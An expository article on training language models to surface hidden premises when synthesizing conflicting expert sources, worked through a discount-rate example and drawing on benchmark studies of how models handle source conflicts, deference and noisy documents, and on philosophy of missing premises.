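# Training language models to surface hidden premises when synthesizing conflicting expert sources

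## The task, and why averaging or choosing a side falls short

A synthesis of expert sources is a single account of what several experts have concluded about one question. People now routinely ask language models to write these accounts. When the experts agree, the model mostly has to condense their conclusions. When they disagree, it can blend their conclusions, adopt one of them, or show which unstated assumptions lead each expert to a different conclusion. Training a model to surface those assumptions reliably is still an open problem. No known published work trains or tests the whole task at once, so the evidence comes from neighbouring fields, mainly argument mining, summarization, debate and forecasting.

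An argument has a conclusion, the claim that someone wants others to accept, and premises, the claims that support it. A hidden premise is a claim that a source's argument relies on but the source does not state. Somebody who writes "the bridge is sixty years old, so it needs an inspection" relies on the claim that bridges of that age need inspecting, and hardly anyone would bother to write that down. Logicians call an argument with at least one premise, or the conclusion, left out an enthymeme. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, describe two rather different reasons for leaving premises out. Repeating what the audience already accepts is a waste of words, so many omissions are innocent. But an omission also lets a doubtful claim pass without anyone examining it, and arguers tend to keep their weaker reasons to themselves.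 On the page the two look alike. (Which unstated claims an argument really relies on is itself a matter of dispute among argumentation theorists.)

Argument mining automatically identifies which sentences in a text are premises, which are conclusions, and which support which. Multi-document summarization automatically produces one summary from several documents. Its characteristic failure when those documents conflict is smoothing, which means writing a summary that shows more agreement than the sources contain. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) describes language models that average disagreement away and let the majority's position dominate.

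In retrieval-augmented generation, a search step fetches passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input, which the model then uses to write its answer. A premise may be missing from these passages even though the source states it. For example, the search step may fetch page 3 when the premise is on page 40. In that case, fetching page 40 is better than guessing the premise.

Two kinds of training can change how a model handles such material. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, such as pairs of conflicting sources, each pair with a good synthesis. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure gives each answer a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely.

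### Two analysts and one project

Suppose a project costs $10 billion now and prevents $100 billion of damage in 100 years. Whether it is worth doing depends on what a benefit a century away is worth today. Economists answer that with a discount rate, an annual percentage by which they mark down future benefits. At 3%, £103 a year from now has a present value of £100, to borrow the illustration in *Debating Climate Economics* (2019). Over longer delays the markdown compounds. A benefit F that arrives in T years has, at an annual rate r, the present value

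PV = F / (1 + r)^T

Analyst A discounts at 1.4% a year. Since 1.014 to the hundredth power is about 4.02, A values the benefit at about $24.9 billion and recommends the project. Analyst B discounts at 4%. Since 1.04 to the hundredth power is about 50.5, B gets about $2.0 billion and recommends against it. Neither analyst states the rate in the passage that the model reads, so the model's input amounts to this:

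> Analyst A: The project costs $10 billion today and prevents $100 billion of damage in 100 years, a benefit with a present value of about $24.9 billion. It should go ahead.
>
> Analyst B: The project costs $10 billion today and prevents $100 billion of damage in 100 years, a benefit with a present value of about $2.0 billion. It should not go ahead.

A model that averages might write:

> Estimates of the benefit range from $2.0 billion to $24.9 billion. The midpoint, about $13.4 billion, exceeds the $10 billion cost, so the project looks worthwhile.

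The averaged present value of $13.4 billion implies a discount rate of about 2.03%, which neither analyst holds and nobody has argued for. The verdict is also A's. Even if B had valued the benefit at nothing, the average would still have come to more than $12 billion, above the cost. So B's analysis has no influence on the recommendation, even though the synthesis appears to give it equal weight.

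Averaging the two rates instead of the two values gives 2.7%, a present value of about $7.0 billion, and the opposite recommendation.

| Discount rate | Where it comes from | Present value of the benefit | Worth $10 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | Analyst A | $24.9 billion | Yes |
| 2.03% | Average of the two values | $13.4 billion | Yes |
| 2.33% | Break-even point | $10.0 billion | Exactly |
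| 2.7% | Average of the two rates | $7.0 billion | No |
| 4% | Analyst B | $2.0 billion | No |

*Positively gamma discounting* (Freeman and Groom, 2014) argues that the correct way to average depends on why the experts differ. It revisits a survey in which more than 2,000 economists told the economist Martin Weitzman what discount rate to use for projects against climate change. Weitzman combined their answers by averaging present values, as the first synthesis does. Because the compounding formula is curved, this method always yields a rate below the average of the rates, and the gap grows with the delay. For analysts A and B, the implied rate is about 2.7% for a benefit one year away, 2.03% at a century and 1.6% at four centuries.

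If the economists were reporting ethical views about what people today owe to later generations, surveying more of them only measures the disagreement more precisely, and Weitzman's method is one defensible, though contested, way to combine those views. If they were forecasting future interest rates, each additional expert adds information, the errors partly cancel, and the combined rate falls much more slowly as the delay grows. Freeman and Groom found that the first reading gave a cost per ton of carbon emissions three times as high as the second, even when they assumed that all the forecasts together held only as much information as twelve independent ones. The survey's wording allowed both readings. Averaging therefore depends on a premise about what kind of disagreement this is, and the first synthesis leaves that premise unstated, along with the other two.

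A model that chooses a side might write:

> The project is not worth its cost. The benefit has a present value of only about $2.0 billion, although some analysts put it higher.

Unlike the average, this answer is a position somebody holds. Choosing a side is also sometimes right. If A had misplaced a decimal point, or used a damage estimate that later measurements replaced, the model should say so and go with B. But neither analyst made a mistake. A reader of this version cannot tell why "some analysts" go higher, or what would have to be true for them to be right. Someone whose finance ministry prescribes a 2% rate would get the wrong answer and have no way to notice.

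Surfacing the premise looks like this:

Both analysts accept that the project costs $10 billion and prevents $100 billion of damage in 100 years. They differ in how heavily they discount future benefits. Neither passage gives a rate, but the figures imply about 1.4% a year for A and about 4% for B. The project is worth its cost only if the right rate is below about 2.33%. The right rate depends partly on how fast the economy will grow and partly on how much weight people today should give to people a century from now.

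The threshold comes from setting the present value equal to the cost: 100 / (1 + r)^100 = 10, so r is the hundredth root of 10, minus 1. The reader with the 2% rule can now see that the project passes. A reader with no view about discounting at least knows that they need to form one about the rate. The drawback is that someone who wanted a yes or no gets a condition instead. That seems the honest answer when the sources support nothing firmer, though a model that answered every question this way would be tiresome.

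The hidden premise in this example is easier to recover than in most real cases, where there is no equation to solve. Here it is a number, and solving the formula for it gives (100 / 24.9)^(1/100) − 1, or about 1.4%. Even this calculation assumes that each analyst used one constant rate for the whole century, which the passages do not say.

### The dispute behind the numbers

The two rates resemble those in a real argument over climate policy. Nicholas Stern led a 2006 review for the British government that called for urgent, deep cuts in emissions. The Yale economist William Nordhaus favoured modest cuts at first, tightening over time. Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, wrote that Stern's recommendations "depend decisively on the assumption of a near-zero social discount rate" and would not hold if market-based assumptions replaced it. Nordhaus,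 himself a party to the dispute, had identified a crux, which is a premise on which sources differ and whose change could alter at least one source's conclusion. The philosopher John Broome, in Scientific American's *The Ethics of Climate Change*, did the same calculation for Stern and Nordhaus that the constructed example does for A and B. A trillion dollars' worth of goods a century away is worth $247 billion today at Stern's 1.4%, and $2.5 billion at the roughly 6% that Broome attributed to Nordhaus.

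Stern's rate is given as 1.4% wherever it appears, but sources differ on Nordhaus's. In a 2008 letter to the New York Review of Books, Nordhaus gave it as 4%. In the same issue Dimitri Zenghelis, a co-author of the Stern review, put it at 5.5% for the next fifty years, with 4% only as an average over the century. *Discounting for climate change*, by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, lists 5%. These differences don't affect the constructed project, because all of the figures are well above 2.33%. But a model that supplied "Nordhaus's rate" from memory would be treating the figure as settled when informed readers disagree about it.

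The terminology can also mislead. Stern's "near-zero" rate and his 1.4% rate measure different things. Nordhaus's 2006 paper used "social discount rate" for the discount on the welfare of future people, which is 0.1% a year in Stern's review, and distinguished it from the discount on goods. Freeman and Groom use the same phrase for the rate that applies to costs and benefits. A synthesis that compared Stern's 0.1% with Nordhaus's 4% would exaggerate the dispute, because the two rates measure different quantities.

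The standard link between the two is the Ramsey equation, which Greaves sets out as

r = δ + ηg

where r is the discount rate on goods, δ is the discount on future welfare merely because it lies in the future, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. In her table Stern's inputs are δ = 0.1%, η = 1 and g = 1.3%, which gives 1.4%. Those for Nordhaus are 1%, 2 and 2%, which gives 5%.

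The hidden premise therefore rests on further premises, some factual and some ethical. Growth is a factual matter, though a very uncertain one. Choosing δ is an ethical matter, because it involves questions such as whether a child's death a century from now matters less than one today. η combines the two. It reflects the rough fact that a second bathroom improves a life less than the first did, but it can also express the ethical view that benefits to better-off people deserve less weight.

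It matters which input a synthesis surfaces. Suppose analyst A starts with Stern's inputs and replaces them one at a time with Nordhaus's. With Nordhaus's growth rate alone, A's discount rate rises to 2.1% and the project still passes. With his δ alone, it rises to 2.3% and the project barely passes. With his η alone, it rises to 2.7% and the project fails. On these numbers, changing δ alone would not reverse A's recommendation, even though the dispute is often framed as being about δ, or whether future people count equally. Nordhaus would object to this exercise, because he argued in 2006 that modelers cannot choose δ and η separately if the model is to match observed returns and growth.

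A disagreement about where a discount rate should come from underlies the inputs. Nordhaus based his 4% on the return on investment, which he put at 3 to 6% a year after inflation. He reasoned that money earning 4% elsewhere can do more for future people than a project that returns less. Broome replied in Scientific American that markets reflect people's impatience, which is no guide to what we owe later generations. More data on interest rates would not settle this disagreement, so a synthesis would mislead readers if it presented the rate as a technical parameter that only needs a better estimate.

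The rate may not be the only crux of the real dispute. Greaves traces the disagreement "almost entirely" to it, but Zenghelis, in the exchange with Nordhaus, argued that Nordhaus also understated the damage from warming. The 2006 paper made the opposite complaint, that Stern's damage estimates were far above those in the literature. The constructed example gives both analysts the same cost and the same damage so that only one crux remains. Real sources seldom differ on just one premise, so a model may have to recover several and work out which of them matter.

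### The steps of the task

Doing this for arbitrary sources, and getting a model to do it dependably, breaks down into six steps.

1. Sort the conflict. Sources may disagree because one relies on an outdated fact or contains an error, because they answer different questions, or because they start from different premises. Only different premises call for the full treatment.
2. Reconstruct each argument as a full list of premises, stated and hidden, with the conclusion they support. For analyst A that means adding the 1.4%.
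3. Find the cruxes. The discount rate is one. The project's cost is not, since both analysts accept the same figure.
4. Write the synthesis, marking for each premise whether the source stated it, the model inferred it from the source's argument, or the model supplied it.
5. Train the model to do all this unprompted, by fine-tuning on good examples, by reinforcement learning, or by both.
6. Test whether the premises it surfaces are ones the sources really rely on, and whether the conclusions really turn on them.

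## What models do with conflicting sources, and how to sort the conflict

The first step is to sort the disagreement by its cause, because the right response depends on the cause. Language models without special training often present one side of an unresolved controversy as settled, and they also often hedge on questions that have a clear answer.

### How models answer when search results conflict

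*DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) measured both errors with CONFLICTS, a benchmark of 458 questions, each with about nine pages from Google Search. Two annotators read the pages for each question, recorded the conflict type (the reason the sources disagree, if they do) and settled any differences between their labels. A third annotator then checked the result. The annotators treated answers as compatible if one person could reasonably accept all of them at once. For example, a person can accept both a yes and a no on whether public transport is faster than driving, because the answer depends on the city, but can't reasonably accept both that humans are fundamentally good and that they are fundamentally evil.

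Each conflict type has an expected response, and Cattan and colleagues tried four ways of getting models to produce it. The plain prompt contains only the question and the search results. In the pipeline, the model first predicts the conflict type and then uses that prediction to write its answer. The taxonomy-aware prompt lists the types and asks for a label and an answer together. The oracle prompt supplies the annotators' label, which no deployed system would have, to show how well a model would answer if sorting were perfect. A language model acting as judge decided whether each answer fitted its type, and it was right on 89 of the 100 answers that people also checked.

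Across five models, one of them in two modes, 64.5% of answers fitted with the plain prompt, 71.2% with the taxonomy-aware prompt, 73.5% with the pipeline and 88.7% with the oracle. The breakdown by type is more telling. These are the percentages for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in its reasoning mode:

| Conflict type | Questions | Expected response | Plain | Pipeline | Taxonomy-aware | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
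| No conflict | 161 | Answer plainly | 78.4 | 74.7 | 71.0 | 90.1 |
| Complementary information | 115 | Combine the partial answers | 83.3 | 83.3 | 78.1 | 94.7 |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | 115 | Report the debate neutrally | 36.2 | 73.3 | 69.8 | 87.9 |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 67 | Give the current or correct answer | 74.2 | 75.8 | 78.8 | 80.3 |

With the plain prompt, the model handled about a third of the real controversies properly. In the failures that Cattan and colleagues read, it gave a single viewpoint or leaned heavily towards one. When it was told that it was looking at a controversy, it handled 88% properly, which suggests that most failures came from not recognizing the controversy rather than from being unable to write a balanced answer. When the researchers asked models to name the conflict type, the best was right 65% of the time and the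 worst 53%.

An ordinary accuracy check would have missed this, because on questions with a single correct answer, the models included that answer about nine times in ten whichever prompt they got. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are probably out of date, and the gap between the plain and oracle prompts is the more durable finding. The 88% also overstates how well the models surface hidden premises. A neutral summary of the viewpoints counts as a success, so "analyst A is for the project and analyst B is against it" would pass without mentioning discount rates.

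### What pulls a model towards one side

Sources contain more than arguments. They also have credentials, ratings and confident summaries, any of which can move a model without adding evidence.

*When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (Tang and Lin, 2026) isolates the effect of disagreement. A model reads an excerpt from a medical abstract, a scientific paper or a contract and answers a yes-or-no question that the excerpt settles. It then sees the same excerpt and question again. In one version, the model is only asked to reconsider. In a second, it is also told that another assistant gave the opposite answer, and in a third, that this assistant specializes in the field. The model is given no reasons for the opposite answer.

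Whether revising helps depends on how selective the model is. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, h the rate at which the model reverses right answers, and b the rate at which it reverses wrong ones. Revision gains (1 − a)b and loses ah, so it raises accuracy only if

b / h > a / (1 − a)

To improve, a model that starts at 90% accuracy must reverse its wrong answers at more than nine times the rate of its right ones. The table shows the results when the dissent came from the "specialized" assistant. The last four rows are newer models, which Tang and Lin tested on fewer questions with somewhat different prompts.

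| Model | Decisions | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | b/h needed | b/h observed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1,986 | 292 | 73 | 6.7 | 1.7 | −11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,984 | 395 | 76 | 5.8 | 1.1 | −16.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1,987 | 182 | 46 | 8.7 | 2.2 | −6.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,989 | 255 | 210 | 4.9 | 4.0 | −2.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 1,980 | 198 | 160 | 7.1 | 5.8 | −1.9 |
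| GPT-5.6 Terra | 250 | 28 | 6 | 8.3 | 1.8 | −8.8 |
| Grok 4.5 | 250 | 16 | 4 | 9.0 | 2.3 | −4.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 226 | 9 | 3 | 8.8 | 2.9 | −2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 249 | 3 | 4 | 8.3 | 11.0 | +0.4 |

Of the 1,887 revisions by the five older models, 1,322 (70%) turned a right answer into a wrong one. A model that revised at random would do worse, because most of its first answers are right. All the models were more likely to revise a wrong answer than a right one, but not by enough to offset the larger number of right answers.

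Results for the newer models were mixed. GPT-5.6 Terra looks much like GPT-4o-mini. Claude Opus 4.8 was the only one of the nine models with a net gain, but the gain was a single answer, which is far too little to show that it revises well. It changed only 7 of 249 answers and left most of its mistakes in place, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 changed nearly a quarter of its answers.

Labeling the dissenter "specialized" has some effect, but a smaller and less consistent one than the dissent itself. GPT-4o-mini reversed 10.0% of its correct answers when the dissenter was anonymous and 16.9% when it was specialized, while Gemini 2.0 Flash reversed slightly fewer for the specialist. In the cleanest comparison, where both dissenters gave the same two-sentence argument, the label raised reversals by 4.4 to 5.6 percentage points in three older models and by about 2 points in the four newer ones taken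 together.

One reason not to treat the accuracy losses as a forecast is that Tang and Lin's dissenter always contradicts the model, so when the model starts at 90% accuracy, the "expert" is wrong nine times in ten. Real specialists are right more often, and some deference to them is sensible. But they also give reasons, and in another part of the experiment, adding a reason raised reversals by 13 to 36 points, though the exact figures are uncertain because the prompts also differed in length. For a synthesis, it is worrying that a bare verdict could change a model's answer at all when the excerpt contained everything the model needed.

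A stated verdict also affects how a model interprets the reasons given with it. For *Fin-Bias*, Hu and Zhao (2026) collected 8,868 reports by stock analysts, each of which opens with a sentence that rates the company bullish, neutral or bearish. Models rated the company from the full report, from the report without its first sentence, and from a version with a different, invented rating in that sentence. GPT-5 agreed with the analyst on 94.6% of full reports and 87.4% of those without the rating, while Claude Sonnet 4 agreed on 90.6% and 79.5%.

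The invented ratings give the clearer result. GPT-5 adopted them 33.5% of the time. If it had ignored the opening sentence, it would have agreed with the real rating 87.4% of the time and could have matched the invented one at most 12.6% of the time. Across all the models, adoption ranged from 11% to 60%, with no clear relation to model size.

It is harder to say whether following the analyst is a mistake. Hu and Zhao compared the ratings with later stock returns, and both the analysts and most of the models that saw their ratings were right about a third of the time. Answering "neutral" every time would have been right 40% of the time. Hu and Zhao also showed the models one report at a time, with no competing report from another analyst.

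Still, it matters for recovering premises, which requires separating what a report's reasons support from what its author concluded. One could have the model assess the reasons with the verdict hidden, then restore the verdict and look for a hidden premise that connects the two. Nobody seems to have tested that. Hu and Zhao's remedy was to delete every sentence containing strongly subjective words. This improved most models' accuracy, but it would suit this task badly because value judgments are often premises that a synthesis should report.

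The instructions to the model can add a premise found in none of the sources. In *The Analyst in the Prompt*, Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 3,575 annual and quarterly filings by large American companies and assigned them roles, such as a short seller (an investor who profits when a share price falls) or a neutral analyst. Each model returned one score adapted to its role and another that had to reflect only the evidence, both on a scale from −1 to +1. The role still moved the evidence score, by an average of 0.20 for the four roles in the headline result.

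Most of the shift came from how the models interpreted the evidence, since 69% of it remained on average when every role read identical passages. Part of it came from the search step, because each role searched the filing with its own query and read different passages. In one unusual case, DeepSeek-V3.1, as a short seller, focused on the chip maker AMD's debt terms and a possible merger write-down. Given passages from a neutral search, it discussed revenue growth of 93% instead, and its evidence score changed by 0.50.

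Asaad and colleagues then made the assistant neutral again and described the same outlook as belonging to the user. For the short seller's outlook, this removed between 51% and 87% of the remaining effect. Their neutral reading is only a reference point, and nobody checked that it was correct. Even so, as a simple precaution, anyone building a synthesizer can describe the reader's outlook when it matters instead of telling the model to be a climate economist or a sceptical investor.

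A deep research agent, a model that runs its own searches and decides when it has read enough, can also be misled by a single document that gives a wrong answer. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests this with 100 questions whose answers no single truthful document states. The agent must work out, for instance, which supplier held a valid safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Two separate sets of records lead to the same supplier. The noisy version keeps the question and records but adds one ordinary-looking document, such as a trade-press review, that names a different supplier.

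That one document cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's accuracy from 96.3% to 26.0%, and GPT-5.4's from 81.7% to 15.7%. DeepSeek V4 Flash and MiMo v2.5 fell from above 80% to 1%. A fifth model, Qwen3-32B, lost only 7 points, but it started at just 13%.

In one set of noisy runs, GPT-5.4 found at least one truthful record for every question, but it searched less (4.5 searches on average against 7.1) and assembled a complete set of records for only 16 questions instead of 45. When it received all the records at once, including the false document, it answered 91 of 100 questions correctly. A general instruction to verify the evidence raised its score from 12 to 28. Instructions to distinguish summaries from the underlying records raised it to 64 or 67, though whoever wrote them knew what the trap was.

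The agents favored answers stated directly over answers they had to piece together. An argument with a hidden premise also has to be pieced together, so an agent that stops at the first direct answer probably won't reconstruct it.

### How rarely models name their own assumptions

None of these experiments tests whether a model can state what an analysis takes for granted. Zhang and Coston (2026) come closer in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, but they look for assumptions in the model's own analysis rather than in a source's argument.

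One of their three settings is a child-welfare hotline, where staff decide which reports to investigate based partly on how likely a child is to be reported again if nobody steps in. Past records can mislead them because the children whom staff investigated may have received help that lowered their risk. A standard remedy is to train the predictive model only on children whom nobody investigated. This works only if, among children with the same recorded features, the decision to investigate is unrelated to what would have happened without an investigation. If staff investigated because they heard something alarming on the phone that never reached the database, the assumption fails and the predicted risks are too low.

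Zhang and Coston told language models to use this remedy and checked whether each response named any assumption the remedy needs. Among six initial models, 13 of 534 correctly built analyses did (2.4%). Among five newer frontier models, 95 of 450 did (21.1%). Much of the improvement comes from one model in one setting. Claude Opus 5.5 named an assumption in 29 of its 30 child-welfare responses, while the other four frontier models did so in 25 of 120. The frontier rates for healthcare and employment were 11.3% and 16.0%.

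The prompt dictated the procedure, so a model might have left the assumptions to the user. The tally also relies on a judge model, which agreed less well with human scoring on the explanations than on the code. But the frontier models could identify the underlying problem. When Zhang and Coston gave no guidance, 80% of the frontier set's child-welfare responses explained that past decisions had affected the recorded outcomes, but only 23% included code that dealt with it. Adding a few plain sentences about what screening does and how staff would use the predictions raised the share with correct code to at least 99%.

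So the models had the knowledge but did not reliably volunteer or use it, which is a better starting point for training than ignorance would be. It also suggests that a model writing a synthesis could list the discount rate as a premise and then make its recommendation as if the rate were settled.

### Four kinds of conflict and what each one needs

*ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sorts conflicts by type before it answers. A small classifier compares each pair of retrieved documents and passes the doubtful pairs to a language model. For a factual conflict, the system relies on the source with the best credibility score. For a conflict over time, it prefers the newest source, and for a conflict of opinion, it summarizes each view and says who holds it. When Wang and colleagues treated every conflict as factual instead of sorting them, correct answers fell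 from 71.4% to 63.5% on a test set into which a language model had inserted conflicts.

The sorting was correct about 74% of the time on that test set and 66% on questions with natural ambiguity, and opinion conflicts were the hardest to recognize. Neither ConflictRAG nor CONFLICTS has a category for hidden premises. Both treat such disputes as opinion conflicts and only attribute the views. Four types are enough here, and small changes to the example of analysts A and B show how the responses differ.

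Suppose first that A asked whether the project is worth its cost to the world, and B asked whether it is worth its cost to the country that pays for it. Both can be right. The synthesis should answer each question separately instead of presenting the two answers as a disagreement. Often only the full sources show that they address different questions. Cattan and colleagues found search snippets that seemed to disagree about when Toyota "first came", with dates of 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles described different events in the company's history.

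Suppose B put the damage at $30 billion, using a survey estimate that the responsible agency has since revised to $100 billion. The synthesis should use the newer figure and mention the revision. A figure counts as newer only if it replaces an earlier one for the same quantity. An article from last week may repeat the old estimate, and a recent study with a weak method doesn't supersede an older one with a strong method.

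A model should correct outright errors. Suppose analyst C discounts at 3% a year and reports that the benefit is worth $52 billion today. The formula gives $5.2 billion, so C has misplaced a decimal point. The synthesis should point out the error and use the correct figure, at which the project fails. To call something an error, a model needs a check that doesn't depend on how impressive the source looks, such as redoing the arithmetic or consulting the original record. In *DRNOISE*, presenting the false claim as an official audit report misled GPT-5.4 about as often as the trade review did. Agreement among most sources is also weak evidence, since they may all have copied the same mistake.

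Surfacing premises is the right response in the remaining case, the original one, in which A and B differ only in their discount rates.

Real sources often disagree for more than one reason, so it is better to sort individual claims than whole documents, and to check after each correction whether the conclusions still differ. If B used the outdated $30 billion at a 4% rate, the benefit came to about $0.6 billion. The revised figure raises it to $2.0 billion, still far below the $10 billion cost, so B and A still disagree because of the discount rate. C's disagreement with B disappears once the decimal point is corrected.

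Contradictory research findings, which CONFLICTS puts in the same category as clashes of opinion, are harder to sort. Two trials of a painkiller may disagree because they enrolled different patients or measured different outcomes, and then there is a hidden premise to surface. They may also disagree by chance, in which case there is no such premise and it is better to combine their results, for the same reason that Freeman and Groom would pool independent forecasts.

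### False balance

False balance means presenting a wrong claim as one side of a reasonable disagreement. A model trained to surface premises is especially prone to it, because nearly every wrong figure would be right under some assumption, so the model can mistake the error for a difference in premises.

Analyst C shows how this happens. Suppose the passage gives C's $52 billion but not the 3% rate. A model that recovers the rate as it did for A and B would compute (100 / 52)^(1/100) − 1, or about 0.66% a year. It could then write:

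> Analyst C discounts future benefits at 0.66% a year, which implies that people a century from now deserve almost the same weight as people today. Analyst B uses a higher rate. Whether the project is worthwhile depends on which view the reader accepts.

C does not hold this view. The model mistook a typing error for an ethical position and presented it to the reader as one. The project fails at both B's and C's actual rates.

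In a real case of the same kind from CONFLICTS, a model was asked when the fifth season of the television series *Prison Break* came out. It answered that the season premiered on April 4, 2017, and was released on May 30, 2017, taking both dates from its search results. Cattan and colleagues marked the answer as a failure, even though it includes the right date, because the model tried to reconcile a correct source with a mistaken one. The wrong date may have come from the season's finale, which another page in the results dates to May 30. A model looking for hidden premises could write that the sources differ over whether a season "comes out" with its first episode or its last. That might be a fair guess at how the mistake arose, but it is a poor reason to treat the two dates as equally valid.

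It is hard to estimate how often this would happen, because CONFLICTS has only five questions with misinformation, which rarely appears in the top search results. But the table above shows that when Gemini 2.5 Flash had to consider what kind of conflict it faced, its answers to questions with no conflict got worse, from 78.4% fitting to 74.7% with the pipeline and 71.0% with the taxonomy-aware prompt. The typical failure on these questions was needless hedging. Asking a model to look for disagreement seems to make it find slightly more than there is, and a reward for surfacing premises could easily strengthen this tendency.

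A model can just as easily make the opposite mistake and correct its sources too readily. It might call Stern's near-zero discount on future welfare an error because most economists use a higher figure, and so remove a serious ethical position from the synthesis.

Checking for errors before looking for premises prevents some of the damage, but it can't catch every error. No calculation from the $52 billion alone can show whether C misplaced a decimal point or really does discount at 0.66%. The model has to check what rate C uses elsewhere in the report. If the report doesn't give one, the model should tell the reader that the figure implies an unusually low rate and may be a mistake.

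## Deciding what counts as a hidden premise

After sorting the conflict, a model has to reconstruct each argument, and whoever trains or grades it needs a rule for which unstated claims to include. Analyst A assumes many things, including that engineers can build the project, that "billion" means the same in both halves of the sentence, and that people will be alive in 100 years. Listing every assumption would be useless, but the reconstruction has to include the discount rate.

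### Gaps, presuppositions and backing

In 1982 the philosopher Robert Ennis sorted unstated assumptions into three types, which Hitchcock describes in *The Problem of Missing Premisses*. A gap-filler connects the stated premises to the conclusion. A presupposition is needed for a stated premise to make sense. A backup, or backing, supports a stated premise. Burke (1985), in *Unstated Premises*, gives a short argument with two of these types: "This wine can't be Port. If it were, it would be sweet." The gap-filler is that this wine isn't sweet, and the backing is that port is sweet.

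Analyst A's argument has all three. Its gap-filler is that a project should go ahead if its benefit is worth more today than its cost. The phrase "prevents $100 billion of damage" presupposes that the damage would otherwise happen. The 1.4% discount rate is backing, because it supports the stated present value of $24.9 billion.

In the philosophy of argument, "missing premise" usually means a gap-filler, a premise needed to get from the stated premises to the conclusion. Burke sets aside backing, the support for a stated premise, in his opening paragraphs, and Govier's *The Problem of Missing Premises* also denies that backing is a missing premise. Excluding it makes sense when judging whether one argument's conclusion follows. But in a synthesis, that would leave out the premise that explains why A and B disagree, so a synthesizer needs a definition that includes backing.

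Backing is a gap-filler for an earlier step in the argument. If $24.9 billion is treated as a conclusion drawn from "$100 billion in 100 years", the discount rate fills the gap. One could keep asking what supports the rate, and then what supports that, but a sensible place to stop is where the sources agree. A and B give different present values, so the model should look for the premises that produced them. It can stop at the cost because both sources give the same figure, and how each arrived at it can't explain their disagreement.

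Presuppositions rarely need a mention, for the same reason. But if B thought sea walls already under construction would prevent most of the damage, their dispute would be about A's presupposition.

### What the argument needs and what its author believes

Ennis also separated the assumptions an argument needs from those its author used. As Burke explains it, a needed assumption is one the argument requires to be good. A used assumption is a reason the author actually had in mind, so attributing one is a hypothesis about why they wrote what they did, and it needs the same sort of evidence as any other hypothesis about a person.

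Analyst A used a rate of 1.4%, but A's recommendation only requires a rate below about 2.33%. If the right rate were 2%, A's figure would be wrong but the recommendation would still hold. Writing "A's case depends on a 1.4% rate" in a synthesis would therefore make the case look more fragile than it is.

Helgesson (2002), in *What Is Implicit?*, argues that identifying an implicit assumption takes evidence both of what the author intended and of whether the assumption follows from the text or is a reasonable reading of it. In a synthesis, whether an argument needs a premise matters more than whether the expert believes it, since the reader wants to know what would change the conclusion. The expert's belief matters once the synthesis attributes the premise to them by name, and a single passage is often too little evidence for that.

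Philosophers disagree about whether arguments need any particular unstated assumption. *Necessary Assumptions* (1999) quotes Stephen Norris and Ennis, who advise teachers not to ask students for "logically necessary" assumptions because there are none. Many logic textbooks and admissions tests, such as the LSAT for American law schools, rely on the opposite view. The answer seems to depend on whether the standard for judging the project is held fixed. If projects are to be judged by comparing discounted benefits with costs, A's recommendation does need a discount rate below 2.33%. But somebody could also support the project because people have a duty not to flood their descendants' homes, whatever the discount rate. So a synthesis that states what a conclusion needs should also state the standard being used.

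### The trivial conditional

A natural test of a reconstruction is whether it is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if all the premises are. Unfortunately, any argument passes this test once one adds the premise "if these premises are true, so is the conclusion". With that addition, even "the moon is full, so the project should go ahead" becomes valid. For analyst A, the added premise would read:

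> If the project costs $10 billion and its benefit is worth $24.9 billion today, it should go ahead.

Philosophers call the sentence "if the premises are true, then the conclusion is true" an argument's associated conditional, and "trivial conditional" describes it well. A language model can write one for any argument, and it looks like analysis.

Asking for the most plausible premise doesn't exclude it, as Burke showed. Let P be the stated premises, C the conclusion and Q any added premise that makes the argument valid. If P and Q together entail C, then Q alone entails "if P, then C". A claim is never less probable than another claim that entails it, so

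Pr(if P, then C) ≥ Pr(Q)

A grader who asks for validity and then for plausibility will therefore never have a reason to prefer another premise to the trivial conditional. In an early textbook, Hitchcock tried to exclude this conditional by requiring premises to be testable. Burke replied that anyone who can test an argument's inference can also test the conditional that restates it. He objected to the conditional because testing it is never easier than testing the inference, so adding it gains nothing.

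Govier bans adding the trivial conditional "if the premises are true, the conclusion is true" as a hidden premise. She draws on Lewis Carroll's story of a tortoise who insists on writing down the rule behind each inference as another premise. Each addition creates a longer argument with its own trivial conditional, so the tortoise never reaches the conclusion. Govier also bans adding the conclusion itself, truths about what words mean, and general rules of method such as "the best explanation is probably correct". On her account, an argument has a gap only by the standards of its own type, so an analogy isn't incomplete just because it falls short of a proof. When several premises would fill the gap, the analyst should choose one that fits what the arguer says and believes, with a modest preference for the more reasonable candidates.

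This leaves a lot to judgment, as Govier accepts. She distrusts anyone who claims that an argument surely has a particular missing premise. Her ban on rules of method also works poorly for expert disputes, because experts often disagree about method. If one epidemiologist accepts observational studies as proof of cause and another doesn't, a synthesis has to include that difference.

Hitchcock's later answer is to generalize. One example is the argument that marijuana should be legal because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, which is already legal. The trivial conditional repeats this argument with an "if", whereas replacing the specific terms with general ones produces a principle that people can examine in other cases. But the principle can be too general. "Anything no more dangerous than a second thing should have the same legal status" commits the arguer to abolishing driving licences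 if driving is no more dangerous than cycling. "Any recreational drug no more dangerous than a legal one should be legal" seems fairer. In 1985 Hitchcock proposed choosing the most general version that is plausible in context. Govier objects that any generalization goes beyond what the arguer said, so the arguer may not accept it.

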